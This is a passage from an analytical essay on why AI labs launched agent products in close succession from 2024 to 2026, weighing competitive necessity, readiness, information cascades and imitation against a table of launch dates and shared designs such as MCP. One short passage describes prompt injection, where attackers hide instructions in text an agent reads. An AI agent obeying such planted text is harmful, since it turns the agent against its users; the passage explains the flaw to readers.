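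These figures and the release gaps above come from a calibrated model, not from observations of real labs. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to that model. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ so that racing labs would choose to spend half of their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs were racing, but it cannot show that they are.

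If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers have found typical estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the risk should be higher in a fast takeoff.

The model is also of little use for understanding the sale of agents. Labs use most of the computing power they don't spend on research to serve customers, so a lab that slowed its research could run more agents.

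### Following the crowd

In the models so far, the labs know what an agent is worth. Information cascades arise when they do not.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with two restaurants. A hundred people know that restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the person whose tip favors A happens to choose first. The second person sees this choice, decides that it cancels out her own tip, and picks A because it was slightly more likely to be better from the start. The third person learns nothing new from her choice, so he is in the same position and also picks A. All hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

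Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often a crowd goes wrong. Suppose that agents are worth launching, that nobody knows this, and that each lab's private tests give the right answer two times in three. The first lab follows its tests. The second lab can infer the first lab's result from whether it launched. The second lab makes the same choice if its own tests agree, and tosses a coin if they disagree, because the two results cancel out.

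- Both labs launch with probability 5/9. Both sets of tests are right with probability 4/9. With probability 2/9 only the first lab's tests are right, and half of the time the coin makes the second lab launch anyway, which adds 1/9.
- Both hold back with probability 2/9. Both sets of tests are wrong with probability 1/9, and another 1/9 comes from cases in which only the first lab's tests are wrong and the coin makes the second lab copy it.
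- They make different choices with probability 2/9.

If the first two labs both launched, the third should launch even if its own tests went badly, because the combined evidence still favors launching by 5 to 4. Its launch then reveals nothing about its tests, so the fourth lab and every later lab are in the same position. If the first two both held back, every later lab holds back for the same reason. If they made different choices, their evidence cancels out and the third lab relies only on its own tests.

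Each fresh start gives right and wrong cascades in the same ratio of 5 to 2, so the crowd ends up wrong 2 times in 7, or 29% of the time. A single lab that trusted its own tests would be wrong 33% of the time, so the crowd does only slightly better than one lab. If a hundred labs pooled their test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

If labs are in a cascade, the fact that they all launched agents therefore favors the view that agents are worthwhile by only 2.5 to 1, however many labs join. After only six labs have chosen, the chance that a cascade has begun is about 99%.

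A cascade rests on so little information that a small piece of public news can reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with cases where people conform because each person's payoff depends on what the others do. That kind of conformity gets harder to break the longer it lasts. So if one lab published poor results for its agents and several others quickly dropped theirs, a cascade would be the more likely explanation. If the others kept their agents because going without would put them at too great a disadvantage, that would suggest competitive necessity.

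The cascade model fits the labs only partly. It assumes that each lab sees what earlier labs did but not why, and that a lab's payoff does not depend on its rivals' choices. But labs publish scores on tests such as OSWorld, and when later labs can see earlier results as well as choices, the group tends to correct its mistakes. A cascade is therefore more plausible for beliefs about whether customers will pay, since companies keep their market research private.

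### Reputation, rivalry and professional habit

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, describes how managers can also follow the crowd to protect themselves. Able managers tend to reach similar conclusions because their information partly reflects the truth, while poor managers' information is noise. A board that cannot observe ability directly will therefore think better of a manager who agrees with others.

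In a simplified example with invented numbers, half of all managers are able. Able managers all read the market the same way and are right two times in three, while the rest guess. If two managers both launch a product and it fails, each is 55% likely to be able, because able managers make the same mistakes. If only one of the two launches and the product fails, that manager is 22% likely to be able. A manager who cares about keeping the job may therefore follow a rival even against their own judgment.

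Banerjee points out that reputational herding requires managers to have someone to impress, whereas a cascade can arise even when people keep all the rewards of their own choices. Reputational herding should therefore be weaker at a lab whose founders answer to nobody. It should also leave different traces, because managers in a cascade sincerely believe that the earlier launches are good evidence, while managers protecting a reputation hide their doubts.

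*Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?* (2006), by Marvin Lieberman and Shigeru Asaba, separates imitation based on information from imitation based on rivalry. In rivalry-based imitation, a firm copies a competitor to keep its relative position, whatever it thinks of the product. Neither firm falls behind the other, whether the product succeeds or fails, because both have it and both have spent the same money on it.

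Copying a rival in this way works like insurance. Suppose a lab thinks there is only a 30% chance that customers will want agents. Building one would cost $1 billion, and not having one if they caught on would cost $5 billion. The expected loss from staying out is $1.5 billion, so the lab should build an agent even though it expects the agent to fail. This motive is close to competitive necessity but weaker, because the lab would survive the loss. It builds the agent only because that costs less than the expected loss from staying out. Such copying should be most common between labs that sell similar products to the same customers, because the threat comes from a particular competitor.

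Sociologists have a broader explanation that does not require anyone to calculate. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organizations in the same field become more alike even when this does not make them more efficient, a process they called institutional isomorphism. Some of the pressure on an organization is coercive and comes from governments or from partners it depends on. Some is mimetic, because organizations that are unsure what to do copy those that seem successful. The rest is normative, because professionals with the same training carry the same ideas of good practice from job to job.

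All of these pressures could act on AI labs. A large customer might insist that its suppliers offer agents, and engineers who move between labs might assume that any serious lab builds them. But the theory is so broad that almost any similarity between labs would fit it. It is most useful when it predicts something odd, such as labs adopting the same structure or vocabulary even though this doesn't benefit the product.

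### An experiment on racing

People do not always behave as models predict, so experiments are a useful check. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each played a company developing a technology in competition with one other participant. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending with each further round, and the player in front when it ended won a prize.

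Choosing Unsafe also paid more in each round, but it added to the risk of a setback that could leave a winner with nothing. The researchers set the maximum risk, faced by a player who chose Unsafe every time, at 10%, 60% or 90%.

Their main predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and those who had taken more risks in an earlier task were not significantly more likely to choose it. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results. Participants in that version chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a small to moderate difference.

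In exploratory analyses, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in the round after a rival had chosen it, depending on what else the analysis took into account. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent matching between rivals may therefore reflect pairs that were inclined to choose Unsafe from the start, which is the reflection problem again.

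The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But after a round in which only the participant had chosen Unsafe, participants who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

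The experiment is seriously limited as evidence about firms because every participant had a rival. Without a version in which people developed the technology alone, nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. The payoffs suggest that some of it did not. Before counting the prize and the risk of a setback, two Unsafe players earned 2 each per round and two Safe players earned 1 each, so Unsafe play was attractive even without a race.

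The participants also had no boards, investors or customers, and they risked only their own winnings. They chose how fast to develop a technology, while the labs also had to decide whether to sell one. The results are slight evidence that people who run companies match their rivals, but almost no evidence of how strong that tendency is in a frontier lab.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions differ most on what internal records should contain and on what should happen to companies that stay out.

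| Explanation | Timing | Design | Internal records | Customer demand | Firms that abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive necessity | Soon after a rival's launch, or early to forestall one | Whatever stops customers from leaving, finished or not | Fear of heavy losses, even among managers who would rather wait | Customers leave labs that have no agent | Lose customers, staff or funding |
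| Technical readiness | When the lab's own models become good enough | Similar only where the task requires it | Test results decide the date | Grows as agents improve | Have weaker models, and launch once these improve |
| Shared investor narrative | Around funding rounds and bursts of market excitement | Suited to impressive demonstrations | Investors' questions come up more than customers' | Arrives after the money, or never | Raise less money but keep their customers |
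| Rivalry-based imitation | Soon after a close competitor's launch | Copies that competitor's features | Name the competitor, and may expect the product to fail | May be small, since the launch is insurance | Do not compete with that company, or accept the risk |
| Information cascade | A rush after the first few launches | Follows whatever earlier launches made visible | Weak results from the lab's own research, but sincere trust in others' choices | Uncertain at launch, and sometimes disappointing | Lose little if the crowd was wrong |
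| Reputational herding | Once holding back begins to look strange | Conventional and easy to defend | Private doubts, and worry about how a failure would look | Matters less than what other labs are doing | Have leaders who need not impress a board or investors |
| Institutional isomorphism | Gradual, as staff and partners spread the practice | Shared structure and vocabulary, even where they do not help | Appeals to industry practice or partners' requirements | Large customers expect agents as a matter of form | Have few ties to the other labs |

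## The dates and order of the launches, 2024 to 2026

Public launch dates can help separate the explanations. A company that copies a rival's product needs time to build the copy, so it has to launch at least that long after the rival. A company that launches because its own models are ready might do so a day or a year after its rival.

The table below lists 24 of the best-known launches from October 2024 to October 2026. The last column gives the number of days since another company last launched an agent of the same type. The launch date is the day the company announced the product, even if hardly anyone could use it yet.

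| Type | Date | Company and product | Access at launch | Days since a rival's launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer or browser | Oct 22, 2024 | Anthropic, computer use | Developers | – |
| Computer or browser | Oct 25, 2024 | Zhipu, AutoGLM | Limited test | 3 |
| Computer or browser | Dec 11, 2024 | Google, Project Mariner | Selected testers | 47 |
| Computer or browser | Jan 23, 2025 | OpenAI, Operator | $200-a-month subscribers | 43 |
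| Computer or browser | Mar 6, 2025 | Manus | By invitation | 42 |
| Computer or browser | Mar 31, 2025 | Amazon, Nova Act | Developers | 25 |
| Computer or browser | Jul 17, 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers | 108 |
| Coding | Dec 11, 2024 | Google, Jules (test version) | Selected testers | – |
| Coding | Feb 24, 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Code | Limited preview | 75 |
| Coding | Apr 16, 2025 | OpenAI, Codex CLI | Open source | 51 |
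| Coding | May 16, 2025 | OpenAI, Codex (cloud version) | Pro, Team and Enterprise customers | 81 |
| Coding | May 20, 2025 | Google, Jules (public version) | Free public test | 4 |
| Coding | Jun 25, 2025 | Google, Gemini CLI | Free and open source | 40 |
| Coding | Jul 22, 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen Code | Open source | 27 |
| Office | Jan 12, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Cowork | $100- and $200-a-month subscribers | – |
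| Office | Feb 2, 2026 | OpenAI, Codex app | Mac users, including free ones for a time | 21 |
| Office | Feb 25, 2026 | Perplexity, Computer | $200-a-month subscribers | 23 |
| Office | Mar 9, 2026 | Microsoft, Copilot Cowork | Limited preview | 12 |
| Office | Apr 16, 2026 | OpenAI, Codex app update | Codex users | 38 |
| Office | Jul 9, 2026 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Work | Mobile, web and desktop | 122 |
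| Personal | May 2026 | Google, Gemini Spark | None yet | – |
| Personal | Sep 8, 2026 | Meta, Muse | Free in the US | About 112 |
| Personal | Sep 29, 2026 | OpenAI, dots | Pro, Business and Enterprise customers | 21 |
| Personal | Oct 8, 2026 | Google, Gemini agent | Private preview for businesses | 9 |

The word "launch" covers events that differed widely in who could use the agent and how much. Anyone in the US could use Muse for free on the day Meta announced it, while Google opened its Gemini agent only to some business customers and gave no date for anyone else (Sood, 2026, *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*). Even paying customers often got limited use. ChatGPT agent came with 400 messages a month for Pro subscribers and 40 for other paying users (MacRumors, 2025).

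The order would change if launches were dated from the day the public could use each product. Google announced Jules 75 days before Anthropic announced Claude Code, but opened Jules to the public about five weeks after anyone could download Codex CLI.

### How long a copy takes

A gap between launches can rule out copying only if it is shorter than the time needed to build the product, and that time varies a great deal. Some agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, need a newly trained model, and training one usually takes months. Platformer explained at Operator's launch that OpenAI had trained a model specifically to use the buttons, menus and text fields on a screen.

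An agent that runs on an existing model needs only a harness, which can be built in weeks. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026, *11 posts tagged "general-agents"*), the first code for OpenClaw, the open-source agent that several companies rushed to match in early 2026, dates from November 25, 2025. By February 21, 2026, other developers had released at least five smaller agents of the same kind, including NanoClaw, whose core was about 4,000 lines long.

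Copying is faster still when the original is open source. Alibaba's developers built Qwen Code from Gemini CLI's code and released it 27 days after Google released Gemini CLI. So a product released within a month of a rival's was not necessarily in development before the rival's came out.

A gap of three weeks is good evidence against copying if the later product needed a new model, weak evidence if it needed only a harness, and almost none if the company added a single feature to an existing product. Long gaps are less informative, because a product that arrives four months after a rival's could be a copy or an independent project that took four months longer.

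### Computer and browser agents

Zhipu, a Chinese lab, announced AutoGLM three days after Anthropic announced computer use. AutoGLM operated phone apps and Anthropic's agent operated a desktop computer, but both worked by looking at a screen and deciding where to tap or click. Zhipu could not have built its agent in three days, so the two projects must have run in parallel.

Three companies also announced agents in the same week of January 2025, too close together for any of them to have copied the others. On the Wednesday, Google announced that Gemini on phones could carry out a task across several apps. On the Thursday, Perplexity announced a similar agent for Android and OpenAI launched Operator. But all three could have spent the previous three months studying Anthropic's launch.

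Operator launched 93 days after computer use, possibly long enough for OpenAI to copy it, but reporters had learned of OpenAI's plan well before the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024), published on November 14, relays a Bloomberg report that executives had told staff to expect Operator in January. Google was planning a December release for its own agent, then called Project Jarvis, which would shop and book travel in Chrome. It unveiled Project Mariner that month.

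The report about Operator appeared 23 days after Anthropic's launch. To copy Anthropic, OpenAI would have had to see the product, decide to build its own, and choose its form and release month within about three weeks, which is possible but unlikely. Anthropic's launch may still have affected how urgently OpenAI treated a project it already had.

Manus is harder to judge. A startup founded in China launched it 42 days after Operator and ran it on other companies' models, so the startup did not need to train one from scratch. A small team could have copied the general idea in that time, but we cannot tell from the dates whether this one did.

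### Coding agents

Google announced Jules to selected testers before OpenAI had released either version of Codex. It opened Jules to the public 160 days later, four days after OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex. The two products did much the same thing, letting a programmer assign a task to an agent that worked on it in the cloud. A reader who saw only the two launch dates might wrongly think that Google had rushed out a response.

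The launches of agents that run in a terminal, a window for typed commands, look more like a sequence of responses. Codex CLI came out 51 days after Claude Code, and Gemini CLI 121 days after Claude Code. OpenAI and Google already had capable models, so each had time to build a terminal agent after seeing Anthropic's. The dates are compatible with imitation, but equally with three teams noticing that programmers already do much of their work in a terminal.

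Chinese labs released models for agents in the same months. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, lists two from July 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 from Zhipu (by then called Z.ai). MiniMax released its M2 model and an accompanying agent in October. These labs gave away their models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, so each release also made agents easier for others to build.

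Some of these products did not last. OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in less than six months. In May 2026, according to Willison, Google announced that Gemini CLI would stop working with its AI subscriptions on June 18 and that a closed-source tool would replace it. A list of launches makes the wave look more successful than it was, because it doesn't show which products companies later dropped.

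### Office agents

By early 2026 several companies had a coding agent that could do much more than write code. Willison described Codex as "a general agent harness disguised as a tool for programmers", and Anthropic introduced Cowork as a version of Claude Code for other kinds of work. A lab that already had such a harness mostly needed to add a friendlier interface to launch a general agent. Labs could therefore copy each other quickly, and they were also likely to reach the same product independently, because every lab with a coding agent could see the same next step.

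Microsoft's Copilot Cowork came 56 days after Claude Cowork. Microsoft developed it with Anthropic, so it is not a rival's copy, and it shouldn't count as a separate discovery that the time was right for office agents.

OpenAI gave Codex a large update in April 2026, and some of the additions seemed to "mimic" Claude Code, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex's agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026). In March, Anthropic had let Claude Code and Cowork control a user's computer remotely, and OpenAI's update gave Codex a similar ability.

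But OpenAI had been first in February. Its new Codex app could run tasks on a schedule from February 2, and Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork 23 days later, on February 25. Both features worked only while the user's computer was on. In April, OpenAI followed Anthropic by about a month.

Both companies may have been responding to OpenClaw rather than copying each other. OpenClaw had become hugely popular by early February, and Willison considered scheduling and control from a phone to be among its main attractions. If so, the labs' features would have appeared in about the order they did, and an observer who overlooked OpenClaw would conclude that the labs were copying each other.

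OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July, almost six months after Cowork. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) describes an agent that gathers material from a user's apps and files and turns it into documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Willison found that the desktop version was in effect Codex with a less intimidating appearance. OpenAI had ample time to copy Cowork, but it had already been selling most of the underlying product before Cowork existed.

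### Personal agents

Meta announced Muse on September 8, 2026. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, keeps working after the user closes the app, and asks for approval before sending an email or buying something. Three weeks later, OpenAI launched dots. Each dot also has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock, and connects to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026).

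*Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) calls dots "an answer to Meta's Muse". This is a reasonable description of how OpenAI presented the product, but a doubtful account of where it came from. Three weeks is very little time to build an agent, give every user a cloud computer and connect thousands of apps. OpenAI had also hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, in February, so it had probably been interested in this kind of product for at least seven months. In three weeks, OpenAI could still have changed the price, the publicity and perhaps the launch date.

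The two companies also started with different customers. Meta offered Muse free to the general public, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, while OpenAI sold dots to businesses and to subscribers on its more expensive plans. Earlier on the day OpenAI launched dots, Meta announced that Muse could connect to tools used by small businesses, so it could not have been responding to the launch. But someone who saw the two products a month later might have assumed that one company had followed the other in catering to businesses.

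On October 8, the head of Google's cloud business announced the Gemini agent (Kurian, 2026, *Gemini at Work 2026*). It can act as one person's assistant or as a member of a team, with its own email address and calendar. *请来Claude老祖，谷歌能借Agent翻身吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, describes Google as late to the race that Muse had started, but also gives evidence that Google had been working on agents for some time. Google launched Agentspace, which let employees search across company systems and build agents, in December 2024. It added automated workflows in April 2025 and folded Agentspace into a larger product that October.

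字母榜 blames the delay on Google's size. A startup can design an agent from scratch, while Google has to connect products that separate teams built over 20 years and worry about who is responsible if something goes wrong. If this is right, the order of the launches partly reflects how companies are organized, and a large company might launch last even if it was the first to decide to build an agent.

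Anthropic's Claude Duet also appeared in October, so at least four companies had released new personal agents in about two months.

### Are the launches unusually close together?

The table has 23 gaps between consecutive launches of any type, and ten of them are three weeks or less. Random dates would produce a similar pattern, so the short gaps alone don't show that the companies were reacting to one another.

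The 24 launches span 716 days. If the launches between the first and the last had fallen on random days, the probability that any particular gap would be longer than 21 days is:

(1 − 21/716)^22 ≈ 0.52

By chance alone, about 11 of the 23 gaps between launches (48%) would be three weeks or less. The actual number is 10. When this many companies are launching products, some launches will closely follow others even if no company pays attention to its rivals.

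The calculation is rough because the table lists only some of the launches. For example, it has none between July 2025 and January 2026, although OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in those months. A fuller list would shorten both the actual gaps and the gaps expected from chance. The calculation also tests only whether the launches cluster within the two years. It does not show why the wave began in late 2024, and the explanations differ at least as much on that question.

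The gaps between rivals' launches got shorter. The median gap in the last column of the table is about six weeks for computer or browser agents and for coding agents, but about three weeks for office agents and for personal agents. Faster imitation or the spread of reusable harnesses could explain the change. But gaps also shrink automatically when more companies join a market, and each of the later groups has only a handful of launches.

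### Why a launch date is not a decision date

Rivals can affect when a company releases a product without having had any influence on its decision to build it.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse, which launched on September 8, as long in development. Six days before the launch, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that a new model would help with the personal agents Mark Zuckerberg had talked about on earnings calls, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Rivals who listened to those calls could have started work on a competing agent before Muse existed, so a copy could even have launched before Muse did.

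A smaller example is OpenAI's business product Presence, which OpenAI (2026) called "proven" and "battle-tested" on the day it launched, July 22, 2026. These are advertising claims, but if they are even partly true, customers had been using Presence for some time before the launch.

Several things unrelated to agents can also change a launch date. Companies like to announce products at their own conferences, which they usually schedule months ahead. OpenAI launched dots at its developer event, and Google used its annual conferences for Jules, Gemini Spark and the Gemini agent. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work with a new family of models, GPT-5.6, after giving the Trump administration time to review security concerns about the models. OpenAI reportedly delayed Operator over fears that a malicious web page could hijack it.

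A lack of computing power can also hold back a launch. Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because more people wanted to use it than the company could serve. A company that foresees this problem may keep a finished agent to itself, or sell it only to the customers who pay most. Wang told Axios that the paid versions of Muse help Meta cover the cost of computing.

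Kimi K3 is also the best-known case in which rivals seem to have timed their releases. Moonshot released it on July 16, and it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which ranked first, and Google released several models. Training a frontier model takes longer than a few days, so Anthropic must have had Opus 5 nearly ready. Some commentators inferred that American labs keep finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor gets too close. Taboga considers the timing consistent with this, but notes that no public evidence confirms it.

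Anthropic had roughly a 7% chance of releasing a leading model in any given week, based on the rate of releases in Zhang and colleagues' OpenRouter data. Even if a deliberate response was certain to come within a week, the timing of Anthropic's release would favor a deliberate response over coincidence by at most about 15 to 1.

But few people had named Anthropic in advance. If Google or OpenAI had released a leading model that week instead, commentators would have told the same story about them. The chance that at least one company would do so was about 23%, which reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1. Releases may also have become more frequent since those data were collected. In the week of September 2, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all announced new models.

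If labs do keep products in reserve, that would count somewhat against the readiness explanation, which predicts that each lab will launch soon after its models become good enough. Competition would then determine the week of a launch, but not necessarily whether the product existed, since a company can only hold back something it has already chosen to build.

### What the AI Agent Index counted

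The table of launches is hand-picked, so it helps to compare it with an index that Staufer and colleagues compiled by rule. They began with 95 candidates, which they found by giving research queries to language models. They then checked these against other lists, consulted two experts on Chinese AI, and ended with 30 agents.

Besides meeting the definition of an agent, a product had to show some sign of importance. This meant having at least 10,000 online searches, at least 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several groups of major AI companies, such as those that had signed international safety commitments. The product also had to be publicly available by December 31, 2025, usable without programming skills, and suited to general tasks.

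The index covers 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business processes. American companies made 21 of the 30, and Chinese companies made 5. The other 4 came from SAP and n8n in Germany, Opera in Norway, and Manus, which the index assigns to the Cayman Islands because its parent company is registered there. Manus would count as Chinese if companies were classified by where their founders started out.

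Developers released 24 of the 30 products, or gave them major agentic updates, in 2024 and 2025. This finding is less dramatic than it sounds, because it includes older products that gained new abilities, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, which both date from 2022. Very few products in 2022 could have met the definition, so nearly anything that qualified was bound to be new or newly updated.

The rules also limit what the index shows about the launches. Because they exclude limited previews, neither Google's Gemini agent nor Project Mariner would have qualified on the day Google announced it. They also exclude agents that do only one kind of work, such as GitHub Copilot, which only writes code, but include Claude Code because people can use it for other tasks. Under the size rule, a product from a billion-dollar company can qualify even if hardly anyone uses it, while a small company's product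 must be popular. The index also omits agents that companies built for their own staff, so it does not show whether a lab had a working agent for a year before deciding to sell one.

Even so, the index supports the claim that something changed in late 2024. It shows a surge of qualifying releases beginning then, and its rules did not favor late 2024 over, say, early 2024.

### Attempts before 2024

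Researchers were trying to build agents long before 2024, so the labs did not get the idea from one another that year. In 2017, researchers at Stanford and OpenAI, including Tianlin Shi and Andrej Karpathy, published *World of Bits*, a set of web tasks for training AI to use a keyboard and mouse. Many of the tasks were tiny, such as clicking the right button or filling in a short form. The researchers trained their agents on human demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, but the agents still did much worse than people. In 2026, Karpathy bought a Mac Mini to experiment with OpenClaw and its imitators.

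Adept, a startup, demonstrated an agent called ACT-1 in September 2022. It worked inside a browser and could search for houses or update sales records from a typed request. Adept never put it on general sale. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's founders and licensed its technology, and in March 2025 a laboratory at Amazon led by one of those founders released Nova Act. Amazon's entry in the table therefore grew out of a project that began more than two years before Anthropic released computer use.

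AutoGPT appeared on March 30, 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was a free program that let the model set itself subtasks and work through them in a loop. A great many people tried it, and most found that it kept repeating the same steps, lost track of its goal and ran up large bills. The harness was crude but had the basic parts of a modern agent, and its main limitation was the model.

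This history is good evidence that the launches came when the technology was ready. People with money, talent and a clear idea of the product tried for years and failed, and then several companies succeeded within months of one another. Imitation alone cannot explain this timing, because by 2023 anyone could have copied AutoGPT, but the copy would not have worked either.

Readiness explains the exact dates less well. When researchers introduced the OSWorld test in April 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks. Anthropic's model scored 14.9% that October, which was only slightly better, and the big jump came only with Operator. If Anthropic was waiting for its models to become good enough, its standard was low. Staufer and colleagues also point out that models such as GPT-4 are older than most of the agents in their index, and they treat the arrival of capable models and the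 arrival of products as separate events.

Competitive necessity alone does not explain the timing of the launches, because the labs were already competing hard in early 2023. Google was in such a hurry to answer ChatGPT that it promoted its Bard chatbot with an example containing a factual error, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. If rivalry were enough to produce agents, the labs should have been selling them that year. Competition may have made them launch agents as soon as they could, or even somewhat sooner than they should have, but it could have very little effect until the models improved.

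## Shared designs, standards and models

If two products share a feature that any working agent needs, the resemblance fits technical readiness about as well as it fits copying. But if they share an arbitrary detail, such as the name of a file, they probably got it from each other or from a common source. Similarly, mapmakers have sometimes drawn streets that do not exist, and a rival's map with the same false street is almost certainly a copy, while one that shares only the real streets may come from a separate survey.

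A matching file name can be much stronger evidence of copying than a shared feature that both products need. To use invented numbers, if a team working independently would include the feature 95% of the time and a copier always would, finding it in both products is only about 1.05 times as likely if the second team copied. If an independent team would choose the same file name one time in 200 and a copier would keep it half the time, a matching name is 100 times as likely if the second team copied.

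### The common design, step by step

In June 2025, Willison (2026) asked the cloud version of Codex to remove the raw formatting symbols that appeared in social media previews of his blog posts. This small job shows how the parts of an agent fit together.

1. The harness prepared a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which mistakes can do little damage. It held a copy of the blog's code on OpenAI's servers, and a script from Willison installed the database that the blog needs. He left internet access off.
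2. The model worked through the job in the usual loop of tool requests and results.
3. The agent checked its work by running tests, small programs that show whether the code does what it should.
4. After 4 minutes and 12 seconds, Codex returned changes to two files and a new test, which passed. A cloud coding agent usually delivers such work as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can inspect before accepting.

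Many agents also use permission prompts, which stop the loop until the user approves an action. Codex had little need for them because it ran in a remote sandbox without internet access. Claude Code, which runs on the user's computer, can read files by default but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Anthropic later added a sandbox to Claude Code, partly to reduce the number of prompts.

Several agents can work in parallel on larger jobs. By the fall of 2025, some programmers were doing this by hand, with several copies of Claude Code or Codex open at once. In newer products, one agent can start others. *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work* (Dotson, 2026) describes sub-agents that have their own email addresses and storage, and see only the context that people give them.

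Office agents have much the same design. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* describes an agent that turns a request into a plan, works through it in a cloud sandbox, pauses at checkpoints, and shows its recommended changes before applying them.

### Which parts the task requires

| Part | What nearly any agent needs | What designers could have done differently |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | A way to act, see the result and act again | When to stop, and how much history to keep |
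| Tool calls | A way for the model's text to trigger an action | Many narrow tools or one general command line |
| Sandbox | Some limit on the damage from mistakes | The user's computer or a remote one, with or without internet access |
| Permission prompts | Nothing, though cautious users may insist on them | Ask every time, ask only about payments, or never ask |
| Parallel sub-agents | Nothing, since one agent can do the parts in turn | How many, and what each one can see |
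| Checks on the output | Some way to catch errors | Tests, a second model or a human reviewer |

An agent practically has to have the loop, because it could not correct a mistake without seeing the results of its actions. The loop's presence in every product is therefore almost no evidence of copying. Developers have more choice about permission prompts. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT agent stops for approval before a purchase, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, does not. They found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for only 9 of their 30 agents, although some developers may have one without describing it.

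Some features that look like copying come from the customers. In May 2025, Willison wrote that "everyone" seemed to be releasing agents that submit pull requests, after OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all done so within a few days. All three companies were selling to programmers, who had been submitting pull requests for years, and nothing about language models requires them.

A shared flaw does not always show that one company copied another. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day on weaknesses in a range of AI tools. All of the tools were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. This flaw could have arisen independently in each tool, because their language models all have trouble separating a user's instructions from other text.

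### The Model Context Protocol

Agents need connections to outside tools, such as calendars and customer databases. If developers built a separate connector for each pairing of an agent with a tool, ten agents and a hundred tools would need 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, they would need only 110, one for each agent and one for each tool.

Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. The owner of a tool runs a small program, called a server, that lists the tool's actions and the information each action needs. The harness adds this list to the model's input. When the model outputs a request for an action, the harness passes the request to the server and gives the model the result.

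OpenAI added MCP to its software for building agents in March 2025, and Google said in April that Gemini would support it. In December, Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation it had started with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) states that MCP "became the standard for agent connectivity". Anthropic has an interest in that claim, but independent figures mostly support it. At the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues supported MCP, including 12 of the 13 platforms for automating business processes. Only 8 of the other 17 did, and developers often promoted their own connectors over open MCP servers.

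Google also has a protocol, Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate with one another. Only 6 of the 30 agents supported it, all of them business platforms. By April 2026, 150 organizations were using it, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026), and Google was also running MCP servers for its customers.

The spread of MCP is certainly not independent invention, but it isn't evidence of covert copying either. Laptop makers all fit USB ports, which doesn't show that they copied the idea of the laptop from one another. OpenAI had been selling Operator for two months when it adopted MCP, so it already had its own plans for agents. MCP becomes more useful as more tools support it, so a company could have good reason to adopt it even if it thought another protocol was better. That makes MCP's spread different from an information cascade.

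### Instruction files

Coding agents read a file of standing instructions that programmers keep alongside the code. The file covers how to run the project's tests and which conventions the team follows. An agent needs this information at the start of every session because the model retains nothing from the last one.

Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and GitHub Copilot both had such files before Claude Code existed. Claude Code used CLAUDE.md in February 2025, the first version of Codex CLI used codex.md in April, and Gemini CLI used GEMINI.md in June. OpenAI introduced a name without a brand in it, AGENTS.md, when it announced the cloud version of Codex in May. Google's Jules, Cursor and several other tools adopted that name over the summer, and in December OpenAI gave the format to the foundation that had taken over MCP.

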